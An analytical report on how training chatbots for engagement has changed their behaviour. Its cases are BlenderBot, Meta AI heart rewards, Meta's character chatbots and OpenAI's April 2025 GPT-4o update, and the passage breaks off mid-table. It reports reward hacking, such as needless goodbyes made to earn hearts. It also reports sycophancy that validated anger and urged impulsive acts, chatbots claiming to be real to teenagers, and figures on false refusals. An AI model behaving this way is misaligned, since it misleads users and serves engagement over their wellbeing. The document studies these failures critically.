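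The figures on information-seeking qualify the podcast's story about questions. Every label made BlenderBot seek information more often, but so did ranking the candidates by BlenderBot's own probabilities, which uses no data about users. That ranking alone raised the share from 32.5 to 43 per cent, so most of the rise to 47.5 per cent under "replied" may have come from choosing among 20 candidates rather than from the user data.

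### Does a continuation signal produce warmth?

These results suggest that rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations doesn't always make it warmer. The reward favours whatever keeps a particular group of users replying to a particular model. On BlenderBot, that seems to have included controversy. On Chai, where people had come to talk to a friend or a character, it may have been affection, but no one has published the measurement. No one has examined which replies are favoured by the continuation model Meta later built for its character chatbots, so its effect on warmth is also uncertain.

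The BlenderBot study does not show that training for longer conversations makes chatbots cold, either. It counted unfriendly replies, and a model can produce a few more of those while its other replies become warmer. The study did not measure reciprocation or refusal.

In both cases, developers did better when the label recorded how the user reacted to the reply as well as whether the user stayed. On Chai, requiring that the user had not regenerated the reply raised the retention gain from 12 to 30 per cent. On BlenderBot, requiring a joyful answer from the user made controversial replies fall instead of rise. Training on the user's pleasure is also more likely to make a model warm than training on whether the user continues, because friendly replies fairly reliably please people.

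Flattery can also please users, but the study had no separate measure of sycophancy. GPT-3.5 judged 22.5 per cent of replies insincere under the "joyful" label and 20 per cent for ordinary BlenderBot, a difference of only five replies. Pang and colleagues worry that a chatbot which avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice or a user's bad day. If a user writes that a friend has died, the candidate reply most likely to get a joyful answer may be the one that changes the subject.

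## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

Meta AI users can show that they like a reply by putting a heart on it, whereas the BlenderBot researchers had to guess from the wording of the user's next message. Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the assistant on these hearts, then tested it with live users. The hearts therefore changed the chat model itself, unlike the labels in the 2023 Chai and BlenderBot studies.

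### Why hearts

Users give Meta AI only about one heart for every 1,000 messages it sends, but people rarely use feedback buttons in general. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only about 0.6 per cent of turns with a coding assistant.

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they correlated with retention. A heart is also tied to a particular message, unlike a return visit. But the correlation doesn't show that earning hearts makes people return, because people who already like the assistant may both press more hearts and return more often.

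### What the reward model learned

The researchers trained a reward model to predict heart reactions, using a million conversations, of which 100,000 had a heart. At the rate users normally give hearts, collecting 100,000 takes around 100 million replies.

On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85 per cent of the time. Some of this accuracy could have come from detecting cheerful conversations, whatever the assistant said in them. A second check is more reassuring. Han and colleagues scored ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 user prompts, so the differences in score must have come from the replies. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of heart reactions in live tests.

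They also tested whether a reward model can learn to compare replies when it has never seen two replies to the same message. From each pair of replies in the helpfulness comparisons of Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, they randomly discarded one and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on full pairs. However, the random deletion gave every conversation an equal chance of a good label. Real hearts are more common in some kinds of conversation than in others, so the experiment leaves out the problem that makes hearts hard to learn from.

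Han and colleagues read through the training data and found hearts on encouraging messages, on messages that closed a conversation pleasantly, and on factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. One reply that the reward model scored highly ended, "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

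### The live results

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant, each to maximise a weighted sum of rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" version. Hearts and safety therefore had the same nominal weight in the aggressive version, although a reward's real influence also depends on how much its score varies between candidate replies.

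| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent in the moderate version and 28 per cent in the aggressive one. The larger increase amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies.

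Each version answered a million prompts in the live test. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 187 to 374 extra hearts per million for the aggressive version, but from only 7 to 187 for the moderate one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that prompts are independent. An A/B test assigns users to versions, and a user who likes pressing hearts may press dozens. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that ignoring correlations within a user's data makes results look more certain than they are. If the true variance were just 17 per cent larger than calculated, the moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant. For the aggressive version, the variance would have to be about nine times as large as calculated.

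The helpfulness score fell by about 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because such scores usually have no natural zero. If the helpfulness model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the aggressive version's loss of 0.25 points means a rater would prefer the baseline's reply to its reply about 56 times in 100. The figure for the moderate version would be about 52. The aggressive version was noticeably less helpful, but most users would not have seen a dramatic decline.

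### A more cheerful assistant

The most visible change was in tone. A sentiment classifier rated the new replies as more positive, and the researchers noticed more cheerfulness and exclamation marks when they read them. Average length changed by no more than 2 per cent, so longer replies don't explain the extra hearts.

In one example, when a user thanked the assistant, the baseline reply wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while the reply with the higher heart score wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". In another, a user was having a bad day. Both replies sympathised and offered to talk, and the baseline ended by asking what was on the user's mind. The higher-scoring reply was more encouraging, adding that tough times are temporary, but it offered a list of resources instead of asking the user to say more.

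Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users had also given the most hearts in the training data. This fits the idea that people who come for company respond more to a warm tone than people who want a recipe. But the assistant's tone may also have changed more in those conversations, and the heart counts can't separate the two explanations.

Han and colleagues' evidence is about warmth. They did not count reciprocation. The aggressive version overused phrases like "bye, sending love!", which come close to it but are also a common way to sign off a friendly message. They also did not measure sycophancy, such as whether the assistant agreed with more false beliefs or praised bad work more often. Sycophancy is a reasonable worry because the reward model is weak on facts, and a cheerful wrong answer could easily outscore a dry correction.

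### The penalty on valid refusals

The heart model gave low scores even to valid refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped. That's not very surprising, because filtering can remove misleading examples, such as harmful replies that earned hearts, but it can't add hearts that users didn't give to good refusals.

Users may penalise a refusal even when they can tell the alternative is worse. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* rated made-up answers less accurate than true ones, but still preferred the made-up answers to an admission of inability. Explaining the refusal helped only when refusals were infrequent. These refusals were about missing knowledge rather than safety, but the participants' preference shows how a satisfaction signal can count against the more honest reply.

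The effect on the trained assistant was much smaller than one might expect from the reward model's bias. Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one, while false refusals fell by 1.1 and 0.3 points. Both changes are what one would expect if the assistant had become less willing to refuse. But tripling the weight on hearts did not increase either change, so they may come more from differences between training runs than from the hearts.

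The separate safety reward probably limited the bias, but Han and colleagues did not train a version with hearts and no safety reward, so the size of its effect is unknown. In an earlier Meta paper, *The Perfect Blend* (2024), Xu, Helenowski and colleagues kept the two goals further apart. They sorted prompts by type, used a reward for predicted likes on one set and scored harmful requests with a safety reward alone, so the model gained nothing from pleasing a user who asked for something dangerous.

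### Needless goodbyes

The assistant also started ending conversations that users had not finished. When one user only greeted it, it said in the high-scoring reply that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye each time. It also said goodbye when a user wrote only "ok".

Han and colleagues describe this as reward hacking and say they saw it only in the aggressive version. The repeated goodbyes did appear only there, but the moderate version was already saying "bye" more often. The share of its replies containing the word rose from 0.72 to 2.0 per cent, more than 60 per cent of the aggressive version's increase with a third of the weight. Both versions also asked follow-up questions such as "How can I help you further?" only about half as often as the baseline.

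Users tend to press the heart when the assistant has helped them and they are about to leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model learned to predict more hearts for farewells, and reinforcement learning then made farewells more common, even in conversations where nobody was leaving.

This can happen even though the researchers chose the signal for its link to retention, because that link compares users, while the training compares messages. Hearts may well identify satisfied users, who are more likely to come back. But the reward model has to predict which message will get the heart, and that depends heavily on when users press it. Training on hearts can therefore teach the chat model to produce the kinds of messages that usually get them, without making users more satisfied or more likely to return.

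Training on whether users continue the conversation would have had the opposite effect. Chai's labels counted the last replies of every conversation as bad, so a reward model trained on them would tend to give farewells lower scores. Training on different measures of engagement can therefore produce opposite habits. Some companion apps have the opposite fault to Meta AI's and respond to a user's goodbye by pressuring them to stay.

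Nie and colleagues, who later worked on Meta's character chatbots, also tried a model of heart reactions. They found that thumbs-ups, too, cluster at the end of conversations, among messages saying thanks or good night, and judged models of such signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already used thumbs-up data in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

The goodbyes probably explain little of the rise in hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 21,000 more replies per million than the baseline. If those replies had attracted hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, they would have added about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Needless goodbyes probably attracted hearts at a lower rate than that. The change in tone is the obvious candidate for the rest of the increase.

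### How much the live test proves

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two different companies' chatbots. The three versions had the same helpfulness and safety weights, and users were assigned to them at random, so the difference in hearts was not due to friendlier users getting the friendlier assistant. Rewarding hearts probably made the assistant more cheerful and more inclined to say goodbye. The evidence for goodbyes is especially good because they became more frequent as the weight on hearts increased, as the training data had predicted. The evidence for tone rests partly on the researchers' own reading of the replies.

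The extra hearts are harder to interpret because the published rate divides hearts by prompts, so it can rise if conversations get shorter. If users give one heart in every 100 conversations, always at the end, and each conversation has ten replies, the rate is 0.1 per cent. If the assistant then ends conversations sooner and the average falls to 7.8 replies, the rate rises by 28 per cent, to 0.128 per cent, with no more hearts per conversation. Goodbyes in 2.8 per cent of replies seem unlikely to shorten conversations that much, but asking half as many questions might contribute. Hearts per user would have been a safer measure.

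Han and colleagues report no outcome for users beyond their reactions. They do not say whether people with the new versions came back more often, although retention was the reason for choosing hearts, and they leave optimising for retention and trust to future work. They also do not report whether the users who came for relationship support felt better. A user may have liked a kind message but still wanted the assistant to ask the question it no longer asked.

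### A minimum for helpfulness

Han and colleagues propose optimising for hearts only among replies that score highly enough for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. They did not test this, but it might plausibly help.

Suppose a user writes "hi". On a scale from 0 to 1, a greeting would score 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, while a farewell would score 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for hearts. This example leaves out safety because it is the same for both.

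| | Helpfulness | Hearts | Total with hearts at 0.1 | Total with hearts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Farewell | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

When the scores are added, a large enough weight on hearts makes up for the farewell's lack of helpfulness. A minimum helpfulness score of 0.6 rules out the farewell, whatever the weight on hearts. If the user had written "goodnight" instead, a farewell would be helpful and could meet the minimum.

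Xu and colleagues had already built a method that does this for other requirements. The chat model writes several replies to a prompt, and judges (fixed rules or other language models) discard any that break a requirement, for instance by refusing a harmless request. In one version, the reward model then ranks the remaining replies, and training makes the highest-ranked one more likely. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* similarly maximises one goal while keeping others above set thresholds.

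A minimum helpfulness score excludes an unwanted reply only if the helpfulness model scores the reply below it. It would do little about flattery that raters consider helpful, and it might not stop all the goodbyes. The repeated goodbyes appeared mostly when the user's message was unclear, and no reply to gibberish is very helpful, so every candidate could fall below the minimum, leaving the method nothing to rank. In such cases, Xu and colleagues use a prepared reply that meets the requirements or, if there is none, skip the prompt. Skipping it would avoid rewarding a goodbye, but the assistant wouldn't learn what to say instead.

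## Meta's character chatbots: fifteen rounds of engagement training

Between March 2024 and March 2025, Meta produced fifteen versions of its chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger by repeating a cycle of data collection, training and live testing. Nie and colleagues call this process CharacterFlywheel and say its main aim is engagement rather than usefulness.

The characters come from AI Studio, which Meta launched in the United States in July 2024 (Meta, 2024). Users chose a character's name, personality and tone, and could keep the character private or share it. In August 2026 Meta stopped people from creating or editing characters, though existing ones remain active on newer models.

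### One round of training

A round starts with recent conversations from the public and from test chats by staff and outside experts. Raters rank candidate replies by how engaging they are, either in a stored conversation or while chatting with the model themselves. They also flag faults such as false refusals, and sometimes rewrite a reply to fit the character.

These rankings train the reward models. Raters often disagree about what is engaging, and in one experiment the trained reward model matched a single rater's choice only 60 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent before training. When three raters all agreed, it matched them 71 per cent of the time, up from 67. The reward models also become outdated quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 did no better than chance on the next batch of live test chats, and adding that batch to the training data raised accuracy to 64 per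 cent.

The developers then use rejection sampling to build a set of example replies, keeping the best candidate for each message only if its reward score passes a threshold. Some candidates come from a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta never deployed for this purpose, so the deployed 70-billion-parameter model can learn from replies it would not have written. The developers fine-tune Llama 3.1 on these examples, mixed with safety data and older Llama data. They then apply a small amount of direct preference optimisation, mostly to fix urgent safety and style problems.

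The last training step is reinforcement learning on stored conversations, with a reward that covers only the model's next reply. A version that passes safety checks then goes into a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10 per cent of traffic on the new version and 10 per cent on the old one.

### Breadth and depth

Nie and colleagues judge the live tests by two measures. With days as the periods and messages sent as the measure of activity, they are:

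breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total messages sent ÷ number of users who sent any

Suppose a group has ten users, and in a week four of them chat, on 7, 3, 2 and 2 days, sending 200, 100, 80 and 20 messages. Breadth is 14 of 70 possible days, or 20 per cent, and depth is 100 messages per user who chats. If the last user stops chatting, breadth falls to 17 per cent but depth rises to 127, even though the group sends fewer messages. A rise in depth alone can therefore mean that a version drove away its casual users.

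The table shows the eight versions released after the public launch. Changes in breadth and depth are relative to the model then in use. The win rates show how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. There are two reward models, one trained on the public's conversations and one on internal test chats.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | False refusals, user traffic |
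|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 (August 2024) | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% | – |
| V9 (September) | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% | 48.8% |
| V10 (September) | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% | 30.7% |
| V11 (October) | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% | 28.5% |
| V12 (November) | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% | 26.5% |
| V13 (January 2025) | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% | 19.3% |
| V14 (February) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% | 14.9% |
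| V15 (March) | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 20.4% |

Five of the eight versions raised breadth by more than chance would explain, and five raised depth. The best gains reported in the abstract, 8.8 per cent for breadth and 19.4 per cent for depth, came from different versions. The depth figure is for V13. If V13 was compared with V12, which had lost 2.9 per cent in depth, its gain over V11 was about 16 per cent.

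Random assignment makes it fairly certain that most of these versions increased engagement over a week. Each version combined several changes, so the comparison doesn't show which one was responsible. V9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 per cent in a separate test, equal to V9's entire gain. Pictures that the character sent unprompted were the main cause of V10's gain.

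V14 had the largest gain in breadth. It was also better at replying in the user's language, with the share of such replies rising from 62 to 83 per cent for Hindi, from 45 to 90 per cent for Hindi in Roman script, and from 58 to 92 per cent for Spanish. People are presumably more likely to come back to a character that answers in their language, whatever its tone, but Nie and colleagues don't separate this effect from those of V14's other changes.

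A few training choices were tested in isolation. In one A/B test, two models started from the same checkpoint and differed only in the conversations used for reinforcement learning. The model trained on conversations with the latest version had 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth than the one trained on conversations with earlier versions. This shows that the details of engagement training can affect how much people write, but it doesn't show how the models' replies differed.

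### The failure of V12

V12 was the biggest improvement according to the reward model for user traffic, which scored its reply higher in 70.7 per cent of comparisons. But its users wrote less than the previous model's users. The reward model for internal traffic had scored V12's reply higher in only 43.7 per cent of comparisons, which was an early sign of a problem.

Nie and colleagues call this overfitting to the user traffic used to train the reward model, though it also resembles reward hacking. They conclude that win rates should stay below 65 per cent, ideally around 60, and that a wide gap between the two reward models is a warning sign.

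The second rule fits their data better than the first. They write that V13 to V15 kept within the limits, but their appendix gives V14, one of the most successful versions, a win rate of 68.1 per cent on user traffic, which is over the limit. V11 was over the limit too. The gap between the two win rates was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and 3 for V11. But the second rule is based on only one clear failure, so it could easily be wrong.

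It's also unclear what V12's users disliked. Nie and colleagues point to excessive emojis, which they say spiked in V11 and V12. But in the appendix, 16.7 per cent of V12's replies contain emojis, a smaller share than in V10's. The 238.5 per cent change they report for emojis matches the appendix's rise in replies containing lists, from 3.9 to 13.2 per cent, so the emoji and list figures may have been swapped.

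### Friendlier characters with fewer refusals

According to the main text, false refusals on user traffic fell from over 20 per cent to under 5, and replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 per cent. The appendix also reports a fall in false refusals, but its rates, measured on test prompts, are much higher: 48.8 per cent for V9 and 20.4 per cent for V15. In both accounts the rate fell by more than half, though the appendix shows V15 wrongly refusing more often than V14.

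The characters also moralised less. The share of replies with a preachy tone fell from 26.9 per cent in V3 to 18.6 per cent in V6. On a related measure, the share free of preaching rose from 76.3 per cent in V4 to 94.9 per cent in V11.

Positive sentiment is the closest of these measures to warmth, although a sympathetic reply to bad news might not count as positive. According to the appendix, it rose from 47.3 per cent in V1 to 55.6 per cent in V7 and 63 per cent in V8. Slightly more than half of that rise came before the public launch, when the developers relied mainly on raters and offline tests. The big jumps in engagement came later, in V11, V13 and V14. Characters may have become still more positive in those versions, but the appendix gives no sentiment figures after V8, so the jumps can't be linked to warmth from the published data.

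One small experiment shows how a friendly style can spread without a direct reward. The researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply. They attribute this to chat models copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The reward model might also have favoured the excited wording that tends to come with emojis, which was still in the replies it scored. After this, the developers began cleaning up the stored conversations as well as the reward.

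### Who deserves credit for the fall in refusals

False refusals would probably have fallen even if the developers had not rewarded engagement, because they worked on the problem directly for a year. Raters flagged false refusals, and the developers tracked the rate and corrected versions that refused too much. On internal traffic, the rate jumped from 17 per cent in V4 to 29 per cent in V5, which Nie and colleagues put down to over-cautious safety tuning, and it fell again in later versions. Rewarding engagement could also have reduced false refusals, since users dislike being refused and may well leave.

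Meta's rules may have changed too. Nusca (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had loosened its chatbots' guardrails and made an exemption for romantic role-play. A model trained under looser rules would refuse less even without an engagement signal.

Attributing the fall to the continuation signal would therefore require comparing models that differ only in their use of it. The raters' rankings are a more likely influence, since people in Chatbot Arena heavily penalised refusals, but here the same people provided the rankings and flagged the faults.

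The appendix also gives no number for justified refusals. The false-refusal rate improves when a character stops refusing harmless jokes, but it would look the same if the character also got worse by no longer refusing to play a jealous boyfriend for a 14-year-old.

### Why Meta kept user signals out of the direct reward

Nie and colleagues built models to predict what users do. One predicts the continuation signal, which is whether the user sends a message within ten minutes. Others predict whether the user gives a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or written feedback.

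In a small study, the continuation and thumbs-up models' comparisons between versions were similar to those of the raters' reward model, and their scores generally rose from V7 to V12. But users wrote less with V12, and agreement with the raters' reward model is reassuring only if that model is right. The researchers decided that models of user signals were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons.

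The first is delayed feedback. Users give a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so a thumbs-up model favours long answers over clarifying questions. With a companion, the same bias could favour a character that comforts the user immediately over one that first asks what happened.

The second is that thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, so training on them could lead a model to use pleasantries and flattery, much as training on hearts led Meta AI to say goodbye.

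The third bias arises because positive signals are far more common in some kinds of conversation than in others. Nie and colleagues contrast romantic role-play with image requests. A reward model can then predict well from the kind of conversation alone, ignoring the reply. Much of this error cancels out when training compares replies to the same message, but not if a reply can change what kind of conversation the chat appears to be. If romantic chats attract more hearts, a flirtatious answer to an ordinary message might score well because it makes the chat look romantic. Nobody has published a test of this, but it is a plausible way for a reward to encourage reciprocation that the user didn't invite.

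Finally, the models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier. Suppose such a model scores two replies in a happy conversation 0.90 and 0.91, and two in an unhappy one 0.40 and 0.41. It may predict users' behaviour quite accurately, but it barely distinguishes between the two replies in each conversation. A tiny error could reverse their order, and reinforcement learning would then amplify that error.

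The first two biases concern thumbs-ups, and only the last two clearly apply to continuation. A continuation model should have the opposite ending bias, as Chai's labels do. The argument against training directly on continuation is therefore weaker than the argument against training on thumbs-ups. V12's failure made the developers more cautious about user signals in general, although the reward model that scored V12 wrongly was trained on raters' preferences.

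The developers settled on using the user-signal models as extra scores when ranking candidates for rejection sampling. A reply that seems likely to keep the user writing can therefore have a better chance of becoming a training example, but reinforcement learning doesn't directly train the chat model to raise that score. This is a gentler and probably safer use of the signal, but its effect can still compound because each round's candidates come from models trained on earlier selections. A habit that appeared in 10 per cent of candidates and became a fifth more common every round would reach 43 per cent after eight rounds. Whether anything like this happened depends on the weight of the user-signal scores and on how well the developers' checks caught it.

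### Attachment and well-being

None of the measures tracked across the fifteen versions covers reciprocation, emotional dependence or well-being. The characters could have started saying "I love you" twice as often without changing any of the published figures, except perhaps positive sentiment. The training data did include romance. When the developers tried choosing conversations with low average reward scores for reinforcement learning, role-play and romantic conversations appeared four times as often as they should have, because long conversations tended to score lower. The developers switched to conversations where the candidate responses' scores varied most. They don't report how the characters behaved in romantic conversations.

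Published criticism has been about Meta's chatbots in general, and much of it came out before Nie and colleagues described their method. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that assesses technology for families, tested Meta AI and found that it regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real. Neither breadth nor a false-refusal rate would detect such claims. The tests did not single out the CharacterFlywheel models.

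Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* poses a more direct challenge to the depth measure. In it, Robert Mahari argues that time spent with a companion is likely to be a key sign of unhealthy use, and worries about companies profiting from that time. Depth counts messages or similar activity rather than minutes, but the two usually rise together, so Meta could count a change as a success when Mahari would see it as a warning sign.

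V13's 19.4 per cent rise in depth is an average, so it doesn't show whether nearly everyone wrote a little more or a small group wrote much more. If 5 per cent of users sent half of all messages, for example, the same rise would follow from those users writing 39 per cent more while everyone else wrote the same amount. Meta could tell these cases apart by publishing how the increase was spread across users and by asking the heaviest users how they were doing.

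## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more sycophantic. But it has not published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so the evidence is weaker than for Meta AI's hearts.

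### OpenAI's explanation

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first attributed the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its updates using reinforcement learning with several rewards, including for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user from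 earlier conversations.

OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not say what the primary reward measures or how much weight each reward had.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An invented example shows how such changes could still favor flattery when combined. Suppose the old combination of rewards scored an honest reply 0.30 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduced that lead by 0.12. The honest reply would still lead by 0.18 after one change and by 0.06 after two, but after all three the flattering reply would lead by 0.06. Removing any one change would put the honest reply ahead again,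 so it would be misleading to call the thumbs reward, or either of the others, the sole cause.

Thumbs data do not measure whether users continue a conversation, because a user can press thumbs-up and leave, as Meta's developers found people often do. The April update therefore provides little evidence about the effects of training a model to keep people writing. It is more relevant to the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters reward responses that agree with them.

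It's also unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. OpenAI listed them in its first statement among the signals it uses to teach its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other way.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

The update's results looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said the update's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

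The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. It had trained the update partly to earn better ratings, so good ratings in the test were not independent evidence of quality. The live test that exposed V12's failure at Meta was more independent of the training reward.

People in the A/B test may have liked the update for its compliments, which others soon mocked. A compliment is pleasant on its own but looks absurd beside screenshots of other users getting the same one. The people who complained online may also not have been typical users. OpenAI has not published ratings or return rates for the days when everyone had the update, so there is no way to tell whether most users disliked it.

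### What the New York Times reported

In November 2025 the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes how the company chose the April update from many candidates. Engineers kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, then tested them with users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

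Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had doubts about HH. One member told the newspaper that it had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The reporters wrote that the company gave performance metrics more weight than these concerns.

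OpenAI's two accounts of the update mention usage patterns but not return visits. When the newspaper asked about the company's aims, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said it watches whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". She explained why OpenAI tracks return visits, but not how much they influenced the choice of HH.

If the employees are right, OpenAI used engagement signals both to help train the model, through thumbs ratings, and to help choose which trained model to release, through return visits. The choice resembles best-of-N sampling, but among whole models instead of replies. If flattery brings people back and the candidates differ in how much they flatter, choosing by return visits will tend to favour a more flattering model, even if none was trained directly on return visits.

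That is an inference, and the newspaper's evidence doesn't show that flattery brought people back to HH. The engineers had also been trying to improve science, coding and memory, any of which could have made people return. The reporters give no figure for the difference in return rates, so it may have been small.

The newspaper and the company also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams at OpenAI identified a single cause, too much weight in training on exchanges that users had liked. In its published account, OpenAI attributes the problem to several changes acting together. Both accounts could be true if the thumbs reward was the largest of the changes, but nobody outside the company can check without the test results.

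### Sycophancy before and after HH

OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had also received emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI did not add the thumbs reward until April, so it can't explain those emails.

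The newspaper found almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, of whom three died and nine went to hospital. HH was available to everyone for only about three days, but the cases its reporters describe stretched across the spring and summer, and at least one began in March. The count also doesn't show how many of these people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT, so it cannot establish that any version of the model caused the crises.

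### What OpenAI now says it optimises for

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it had changed how it uses feedback and cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

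In the same statement, however, OpenAI said that it watches whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. Unlike time spent, this measure doesn't penalise quick answers, but it still counts someone who comes back every day out of loneliness as a success. OpenAI had moved away from measuring time spent but kept measuring retention, which employees say had favoured HH.

OpenAI's written rules for its models have become more specific. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the models should behave, forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal and tells it not to say yes to everything "like a sycophant", but its list of forbidden goals does not mention the time people spend using the assistant. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described the same part of the document as a commitment to optimise replies for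 users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

The word "non-beneficial" lets OpenAI decide which time counts as beneficial. The commitment is also about time, so it does not clearly rule out choosing between two versions of a model by how many people return to each.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, states that the model should not encourage exclusive or emotionally dependent relationships with users of any age. OpenAI also trains it not to engage in romantic role-play with users under 18 or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. The Model Spec's default style for adults still includes warmth that suits the context.

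### Measured sycophancy

To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 chat model had a sycophancy score of 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

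These are large reductions, and the live figures are more convincing than the fixed test because they cover ordinary conversations. The comparison is with the GPT-4o still in use that summer, not with HH, which was presumably worse. The figures may also somewhat overstate GPT-5's improvement, because a model that has learned to lower a sycophancy score may do especially well on tests that use a similar scorer. OpenAI does not say how similar the training and test scorers were.

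GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4o on a broader test. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 and its successors complied 82 to 89 per cent. Sycophancy is only a small part of that test, and the judge was the version of GPT-5 that scored highest.

### Measured emotional reliance

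In October 2025 OpenAI began publishing scores for emotional reliance, which it describes as unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. This is OpenAI's closest measure to reciprocation, though a model that says "I missed you too" might not break the policy. The table shows the percentage of replies that kept to the policy. OpenAI graded the last reply in each conversation in the 2025 tests, but in the 2026 test it graded every reply in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad ones.

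| Test | Model | Replies within policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August version | 50.7% |
| | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 97.6% |
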